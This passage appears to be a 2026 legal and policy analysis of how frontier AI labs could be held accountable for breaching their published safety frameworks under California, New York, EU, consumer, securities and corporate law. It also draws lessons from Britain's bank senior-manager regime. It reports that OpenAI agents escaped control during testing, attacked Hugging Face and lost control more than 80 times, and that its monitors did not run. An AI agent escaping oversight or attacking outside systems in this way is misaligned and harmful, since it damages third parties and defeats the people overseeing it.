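The ban on false statements also covers what a company tells the public about catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk. A press statement after an incident can therefore violate the Act even if the incident did not. Fortune (2026) mentioned this ban when it covered the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI said it had complied with the law. If a court accepted the critics' reading of the framework, that statement would have been wrong too. OpenAI could still argue that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, because the framework's wording was ambiguous. The same ambiguity would make the breach itself harder to prove.

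The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a gap in the Act. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider the attack serious enough to trigger the reporting duty. Under the Act, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cited a Politico report that the attack also fell outside the Act's enforcement rules.

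That conclusion may be too broad, because failing to report an incident and failing to follow a framework are separate violations. A company can break a promise in its framework even if the resulting attack injures nobody. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI made the relevant promise in a document that SB 53 enforces. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's legal compliance document largely covers models deployed outside the company and omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop development at the Critical level. Critics' most serious allegation about Hugging Face may therefore rest on a promise that SB 53 does not enforce.

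The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute may be easier to bring under the Act. It began before OpenAI published its current compliance document, so the Preparedness Framework may have been the binding text at the time.

How California applies the Act can still make it stronger or weaker. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists design choices that the state makes early on, including how detailed frameworks should be. This choice matters a great deal for enforcement, because a million-dollar penalty for breaking a framework has little effect if the framework contains nothing definite enough to break.

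### New York's higher penalties from 2027

The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will not cover a breach that ended before then. Its amended penalties are $1 million and $3 million, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version that lawmakers passed in 2025. The state's Attorney General enforces it, and private parties cannot sue under it. As in California, breaking a published framework should count as a violation.

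The higher limit for later violations gives a company more reason to fix its procedures after a first case. It would matter most to a company that keeps missing deadlines or leaving out the same safeguard. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a frontier AI law, so one breach could eventually lead to cases in several states.

### The EU AI Act: larger fines for a different violation

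The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It must show that the provider intentionally or negligently violated the AI Act, withheld information or access to a model, or failed to carry out a measure the Commission requested. For a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, more than a thousand times California's limit for a single violation.

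The AI Office also has powers that may matter more than fines. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask the provider to reduce a risk. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In the test scenario, the Commission could use this power to keep the model off the European market while the company completed the biological tests, whereas a penalty under SB 53 would come only after the release.

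In the EU, a company that breaches its framework does not automatically break the law, because its legal duties come from the AI Act. A signatory of the Code of Practice that ignores its framework mainly loses evidence that it meets those duties. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A company that never signed, or that promised very little, must still assess and reduce systemic risk, so vague wording is much less useful as a defence in the EU than in California.

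The provider pays the fine, not the executive who approved the release. OpenAI might argue that only its Irish subsidiary's turnover counts, but the Commission would probably consider the whole group's turnover.

### When a broken promise is deceptive

American consumer protection law applies to public promises in general, though it does not mention safety frameworks. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

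A promise has to be specific enough to check. "We test every model with outside experts before release" meets that standard, while "we take safety seriously" does not. Promises about the future are harder to challenge than descriptions of current practice, because a company can honestly change its plans. But a company that stops following its framework and leaves the text on its website is misdescribing its current practice.

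The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its systems may well care whether the developer monitors its models, but someone who uses a chatbot for recipes has probably never heard of the Preparedness Framework. The FTC normally presumes that express claims matter to buyers, which would help its case if the commitment was clear and in writing.

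A company's first FTC case usually ends in an order instead of a fine. The order can last for many years, and a company that breaks it pays penalties. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. Orders can also bind individuals. The FTC's order against the alcohol delivery company Drizly over poor data security covered the chief executive personally and imposed duties on him at some future employers.

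The FTC is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi revealed on October 15 (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). CBS News described the investigation as a consumer protection matter (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026). On October 26, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

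The agency has not announced a finding against either company, but its investigators can ask executives to say under oath who approved a release or a test. Their answers could fill the largest gap in the public accounts of past breaches, though the public may never see those answers unless the investigation leads to a case or a settlement.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September and sued it on November 16. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 unnamed parties. California plaintiffs often include unnamed parties so that they can add people or companies later. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) said the state was also monitoring other AI companies' compliance with its laws.

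The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its caption does not cite SB 53, but the state could still bring SB 53 into the case because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful practice.

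Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during testing while assuring the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its protections were inadequate. Its opening pages refer to these policies in general terms and do not name the Preparedness Framework.

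The allegation about monitoring looks strong because OpenAI admitted that its monitors did not run on these tests. The state would still have to show that OpenAI's assurances covered this kind of test. Removing safeguards is a weaker point on its own, because the Preparedness Framework itself calls for testing models that rarely refuse.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, by the state's account, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The difference could support a claim that OpenAI misled the public by omission, but much depends on how serious the undisclosed incidents were. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by handing over mostly public material and redacted messages.

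The state wants a court order that would force OpenAI to change its practices, as well as civil penalties, restitution and the surrender of profits. A penalty of $2,500 per violation can add up to a large sum because a court can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, under this law and a related one on advertising. The trial court had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation.

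OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its technical reports and stronger safeguards (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Even if other labs have similar problems, that does not answer the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions. It is more relevant to the nuisance claim, where the court may have to decide what testing is reasonable. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

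Fifteen states have also sought answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Boone counts at least eight states that had already sued the company over harm from its chatbot. Those cases concern a different danger, but one of them shows that a state can sue an executive. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, names Sam Altman as a defendant alongside five OpenAI entities. Its claims include deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

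Private groups are trying to use the Unfair Competition Law more broadly. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), written with three other advocacy groups, targets Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they cannot control. Private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties under this law and must show that they themselves lost money or property, which is a serious obstacle for groups mainly concerned about a future catastrophe.

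### What investors can claim

Securities law protects people who buy and sell shares, so a claim has to concern what the company told investors. The main anti-fraud rule covers materially false or misleading statements made knowingly or recklessly. Investors who sue must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it, but the SEC does not. The rule applies to private share sales as well as trades on stock exchanges, so OpenAI's investors can use it too.

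Anthropic faces a stricter rule because it sold shares to the public in November. Investors who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement contained a material error, even if nobody intended it. Directors and the officers who signed the statement can be personally liable unless they investigated with reasonable care. The Responsible Scaling Officer would normally not be liable under this rule unless they signed the statement or sat on the board. The damages depend on how much the share price fell, and can be far larger than any penalty under SB 53.

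Anthropic's first amended prospectus warned that the company might soon meet its automated-research threshold. Federal appeals judges in California have held that calling a risk hypothetical can mislead investors if it has already happened. If Anthropic had sold shares with only that warning in place, investors could have asked what its officers already knew. The second amendment removed most of this legal risk by disclosing, before the offering, that Anthropic had met the threshold.

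Irreplaceable Education Fund points out that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. After such a warning, investors would struggle to argue that the company hid the danger. But a general warning would not excuse a false statement that a particular safeguard was in place.

Courts have often treated corporate codes of ethics as aspirations that investors should not take literally. In 2017, a federal appeal court rejected a fraud claim against Hewlett-Packard based on its chief executive's breach of the company's code. In 2024, however, a judge let the SEC pursue fraud claims against the software company SolarWinds and its chief information security officer over a detailed statement on the company's website about passwords and access controls, while dismissing claims based on vaguer assurances. The SEC dropped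 the case in 2025, before a verdict, but the ruling suggests that a court would read a precise safety framework more literally than a code of ethics.

### The duty to oversee critical risks

Delaware law governs the duties of directors at Anthropic, OpenAI's main operating company, Alphabet and Amazon. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington and SpaceX in Texas, so those states' laws govern their directors' duties.

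In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court explained that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that information about legal compliance reaches them. Under later decisions, directors are liable if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the information it provides. Shareholders must prove bad faith, not just carelessness. Judges often call this one of the hardest claims in company law to win.

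The 2019 case of *Marchand v. Barnhill* made it somewhat easier for shareholders to sue directors for failed oversight when a company faces one overriding danger. The ice cream maker Blue Bell had sold contaminated products that killed three people. Its board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, even though managers had received warnings. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

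Severe risk from their models is surely just as critical for Anthropic and OpenAI. But both companies have a board-level safety committee and a way to send reports to directors, so shareholders would struggle to show that no system existed. Telling directors about a release afterwards is bad practice, but it still counts as reporting to them. A claim would be stronger if directors had received clear warnings and done nothing, but there is no public evidence that they did so before the Hugging Face attack.

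A 2023 decision involving McDonald's extended the duty of oversight to officers, who must watch for serious problems in their own areas and report them upwards. A head of safety who knew that staff had skipped a required safeguard, and deliberately kept quiet, could therefore be personally liable. On-call employees who misread the signs before the Hugging Face attack would not be liable, since they were not officers and made an honest mistake.

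SB 53 strengthens claims against directors because it makes breaching a framework illegal. Courts are reluctant to punish directors for taking business risks, but Delaware law does not allow them to knowingly break the law for profit. If a board approved a launch in breach of the framework because it judged the launch worth a $1 million penalty, the directors would breach their duty to the company, even though the penalty itself would be small.

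Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. They generally need to have owned shares when the wrongdoing happened, which rules out claims by Anthropic's new public investors over earlier breaches. Before suing, they can ask to inspect board minutes and papers if they have a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing. In 2021, insurers for Boeing's board paid $237.5 million to settle such a case over the 737 MAX crashes.

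### One missed safeguard under two frameworks

Suppose a model has reached its developer's biological-weapons threshold, and staff release it without a misuse filter. The company then announces that it followed its framework. A week later, an outside researcher discovers that there is no filter, but nobody has been hurt.

In one version of this case, the framework the company published under SB 53 reads: "We will install a tested misuse filter before releasing a model at this threshold. The chief scientist will approve the filter in writing." In the other, it reads: "We may apply further safeguards, such as misuse filters, where appropriate." Real frameworks contain similar contrasts. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for work with outside evaluators, while its legal document says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input".

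| Claim | "Will", with a named approver | "May", with no approver |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, broken framework | Survives | Fails |
| SB 53, false statement about compliance | Survives unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith | Fails |
| RAISE Act, for a release in 2027 | Survives | Probably fails |
| EU AI Act | Survives, with easier proof | Survives if the company failed to reduce systemic risk |
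| Deception | Survives if the promise mattered to customers | Weak, unless the company claimed elsewhere to have a filter |
| Securities fraud | Possible if investors relied on the promise and lost money | Weak, with the same exception |
| Duty of oversight | Possible if directors or officers knew of the breach | Possible only if they had no reporting system or ignored clear danger |
| Public nuisance | Depends on the danger to the public | Depends on the danger to the public |

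Under the firm wording, California could allege three violations of SB 53, with a maximum total penalty of $3 million: the company did not install the filter, the chief scientist did not approve one, and the company falsely claimed to have followed the framework. Under the loose wording, the company could truthfully say that it had considered a filter and decided against it. The word "may" would not have required it even to consider one.

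The company's other statements could change the result under the loose framework. If it promised in a sales brochure that the model had a biological misuse filter, customers could sue over that promise, whatever was in the framework. The state could also use SB 53's broader ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk. An investigator should therefore collect system cards, contracts, blog posts and securities filings along with the framework.

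Under SB 53, the company pays the penalty, so naming the chief scientist would not make that person liable. Naming the person would matter more in a case about oversight. If the chief scientist was an officer who knew the filter was missing and signed anyway, shareholders would have a named defendant and a document showing what that person knew. If nobody had asked the chief scientist to sign, the evidence would point to whoever bypassed the procedure. Under the loose framework, shareholders would first have to find out who made the decision.

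If someone then used the model to hurt people, the difference between the two frameworks would matter less. Victims could sue for negligence in either case, and a court would ask whether a careful developer would have installed the filter. The firm framework would help victims show that the company itself considered the filter necessary, while with the loose one they would need to rely on experts or other companies' practices.

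## Whether naming a decision-maker makes a company easier to hold to account

Naming the person who decides on a release could make a company easier to hold to account. An executive whose job title is listed as the decision-maker knows that nobody else will make the decision, and so has a reason to read the test results first. The executive's signature leaves a record, and a missing signature shows that someone skipped the procedure. If the model later causes harm, directors and investigators know whom to question, and the board can replace that person if the answers are poor.

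*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls for a named person on every consequential decision but warns that a record alone only lets others demand an explanation. Someone must also be able to act on that explanation, by correcting the decision, changing the institution or punishing the person. Otherwise, "the name is decoration". The power to act therefore matters most, but a framework can do least to guarantee it. For example, directors can question Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg but cannot remove either against his will.

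### Four objections

Under SB 53 and the EU AI Act, the company is generally liable no matter who made the decision, so naming an officer adds little to the legal penalties. But shareholders bear the cost of a corporate fine, and executives may come to regard it as a business expense. A named officer can lose their bonus, job or reputation even when the law punishes only the company.

A named officer who answers to the CEO might also sign under pressure and then take the blame. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that reviewers judge the decision rather than its outcome, by asking whether the officer disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. Officers judged by outcomes may avoid difficult decisions, much as a surgeon might refuse the sickest patients to keep his death rate low.

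Many industries use the Three Lines Model, in which business managers own the risks, specialists help and challenge them, and internal auditors check both. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI developers need internal auditors who report directly to the board. These auditors could confirm that an officer signed off before a launch and that nobody softened the safety staff's objections. Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise ineffective practices. Finding such auditors may be the hardest part for AI developers, since few can judge a biological test.

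Precise promises invite lawsuits, so a company may prefer vague ones, particularly in California, where a developer that promises less has less to breach. But a promise about who signs is much easier to keep than a promise to hold risk below some level, because the company controls whether the person signs. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it kept its Responsible Scaling Officer. GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about constraints than to retain promises it would not follow, but also suggested requiring board approval for models above a certain capability level, which it considered a relatively easy way to increase accountability. Anthropic has not adopted this as a general rule.

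The officer may also have less authority in practice than on paper, and may sign whatever the CEO has already decided. No wording can entirely prevent that. A company can make the difference easier to see by having independent observers watch a test of the officer's power to stop a system, or by admitting that nobody has ever used or tested that power. There is better evidence of real power for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee than for most bodies in these frameworks, because its chair testified that it had delayed releases.

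### What happened when British banks had to name people

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Senior Managers and Certification Regime took effect for banks in March 2016 and applied fully to insurers from December 2018.

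Under the regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and each firm keeps a map of its management arrangements. Regulators approve senior managers before they start and can act against those who fail to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business. Before hiring a senior manager, a firm must ask for references covering the previous six years, so that people with poor records cannot move between firms unnoticed.

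The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, reviewed the results in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020).

| Evidence | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of senior managers and firms | 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms saw better behaviour in the industry | They were answering their own regulator |
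| Survey of PRA supervisors | About 70% said the regime helped them hold individuals to account | They use the regime in their own work |
| Banking Standards Board survey of employees | 66% believed in 2019 that leaders took responsibility, up from 58% in 2016 | The survey covered a growing range of staff |
| Pay | Firms cut individuals' variable pay after nearly 400 risk events in 2014–2018 | The data did not show that the regime added to the cuts |
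| Reports of disciplinary action | 16 concerned senior managers in about four and a half years | The PRA called the total modest, with about 7,850 senior posts covered |

In its survey, the PRA was asking firms about its own rules, a difficulty it acknowledged. This matters more than the sample size. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the survey reached under 10% of the roughly 1,500 regulated institutions, but about 120 firms is a respectable sample.

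Other accounts from bankers are less enthusiastic. Mondaq reports that a survey of 60 senior managers at 25 institutions found more caution about risk but less evidence of change among other staff. *SMCR*, by the banks' trade association UK Finance, reports that senior managers understood their duties clearly, but some thought the regime encouraged people to record decisions instead of improving the wider culture. Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, concluded that inconsistent messages and hesitant application were holding the regime back.

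The enforcement record supports Hickman. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices conduct, disclosed that among the investigations into senior managers it closed between January 2022 and 2024, two ended in a fine or public censure and 28 ended with no formal action. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* reported 68 investigations since 2017 and only two final notices, the documents that announce a penalty or ban.

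Part of the explanation is that the government weakened the regime before it began. Under the original plan, regulators would have presumed that senior managers were responsible for failures in their area unless the managers could prove otherwise. Yonge, Howse and Harding explain in *New UK Regime to Strengthen Senior Management Accountability* that ministers dropped that presumption in October 2015. Regulators therefore have to prove that a manager fell short.

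The low number of penalties could also mean that the regime deters misconduct, and the law firm Latham & Watkins says regulators see it that way. But firms have to report disciplinary action for conduct breaches even when regulators bring no case, and they have reported very little. There is fairly good evidence that naming people made duties clearer, but much weaker evidence that those people faced consequences.

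Even so, after ten years of experience with the regime, the UK government plans to keep holding senior managers individually accountable. *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes to halve the regime's administrative burden. The government would remove the statutory requirement for firms to certify less senior staff every year, which many firms considered a formality. Some respondents warned that cutting too many senior posts could leave no one responsible for important risks.

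### What AI developers can copy

AI developers can copy the statements of responsibilities and the management maps without waiting for a law. A management map would help most at Google and SpaceX, where authority may lie outside the unit that wrote the framework. British banking rules already cover people at a parent company who have significant influence over a regulated bank.

The rule for temporary vacancies is also worth copying. Firms may fill an unexpected vacancy for up to 12 weeks before applying for approval of a successor. Since April, the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) has required the stand-in to meet the same conduct rules as a permanent senior manager. The PRA considers how long the person has held the post when judging whether they took reasonable steps. A similar rule would have made OpenAI's reorganisation of its safety posts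 easier to follow.

The British regime's regulator is much harder to copy than its documents. No authority approves the executives who release frontier models or routinely asks which of them will fix a particular problem. British supervisors do both with the executives they oversee, and the regime's apparent success may owe more to those conversations than to the documents. AI developers that adopted only the documents should expect a smaller effect.

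Punishment after the event also protects less well against catastrophe than against mis-selling or a bad loan. If a model helps someone cause a pandemic, removing the executive who approved its release will repair very little. For AI, naming the decision-maker has to help mainly before the release, by giving that person a reason to listen and letting worried colleagues know whom to approach.

### Grades, resignations and money

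Public criticism might supply some of the pressure that a regulator otherwise would. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to June 3 and companies' answers to a 35-question survey. Each expert graded the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

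| Company | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B- | 1 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | 3 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 4 |
| xAI | F | D | 7 |

The index did not cover Microsoft or Amazon. Its governance grade reflects company structure and whistleblower protection, while authority over releases counts towards the safety frameworks grade. A company could therefore name every decision-maker and still get a poor governance grade. One of the experts also runs Encode, which helped write the critical review of OpenAI's restructuring commitments, so not all of them are detached observers.

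xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. Reviewers criticised gaps in its testing, the sexualised images that Grok produced, and the absence of anyone with defined authority to decide. xAI also failed to return the survey for the first time since the first edition, which suggests that the grades had little hold on it. Its June framework took effect after the cutoff for evidence, but it still leaves every decision blank.

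The Future of Life Institute urges Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority, which is sound advice. It also wants OpenAI to stop its leadership from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, but that would achieve less than it seems to unless OpenAI also changed who appoints and removes the group's members.

Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Meta is the most plausible example, as it named two decision-makers in April 2026 and rose from sixth to fourth in the next index. But SB 53 had taken effect in January, and Meta had reorganised its AI work the year before, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. Elsewhere, laws and accidents seem to have mattered more. Google's new governance section and xAI's latest framework both echo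 the EU Code, and OpenAI promised to clarify who may stop a test, but only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Resignations may have changed what executives promise. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Days later, Dario Amodei called for slower progress and promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Sam Altman made the same promise. The timing does not prove that the resignation caused either pledge, and by December 2 Anthropic had not written its pledge into its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff pressure does not always favour stronger oversight. In 2023, OpenAI's employees helped restore Altman after the board removed him.

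Investors have strong reasons to want speed. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Some investors have pressed SpaceX to disclose more about xAI, but this has had no visible effect on xAI's framework. Securities law has had a clearer effect on disclosure, since Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had reached its automated-research threshold.

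Large customers could ask a developer to name its decision-maker before they sign a contract. British banks must make a senior manager responsible for their approach to outsourcing. If a bank relied on a frontier model for important work, that manager would have a personal reason to ask who at the developer approves changes to the model.

### What to write, and what it costs

A framework needs only a few more sentences to make it possible to trace who is responsible. The job titles below are examples, and a smaller company could combine some of them.

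| Sentence | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|
| "The CEO and the chief risk officer must both approve the release or internal use of any model that has reached a threshold, or that tests cannot rule out." | Either can delay a launch |
| "Either may delegate in writing to a named post outside the product business, and anyone covering a vacancy takes on the same duties." | Fewer people can approve |
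| "Before the decision takes effect, both approvers sign and date their reasons and answer every written objection." | A little time, and evidence that opponents could use in court |
| "Any unresolved safety objection goes to an independent director, who may hold the release for up to 14 days." | Up to two weeks' delay, sometimes over a weak objection |
| "The safety lead on duty may stop any test, training run or deployment, and only the two approvers may restart it. We test this power twice a year." | Lost computing time and false alarms |
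| "Only the board may change or waive these rules, and we publish every change or waiver within 30 days." | Slower revisions and more public criticism |
| "We publish the job titles of the people who approved each release." | More personal exposure for executives |

The last sentence is the least burdensome, and a company can adopt it without waiting for its competitors. The 14-day hold is probably the most burdensome in a close race, but only it would guarantee that the safety staff in the test scenario are heard by someone outside management before the launch. The record should stay short, given British bankers' complaints about paperwork.

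In California, each sentence would also add to the company's legal exposure if it appeared in the framework published under SB 53. A careful developer can manage that risk by promising only steps it controls and refusing to launch until they are complete. Lawmakers could remove the remaining advantage of being vague by requiring every large developer to name its approvers, which would go further than the duty New York dropped.
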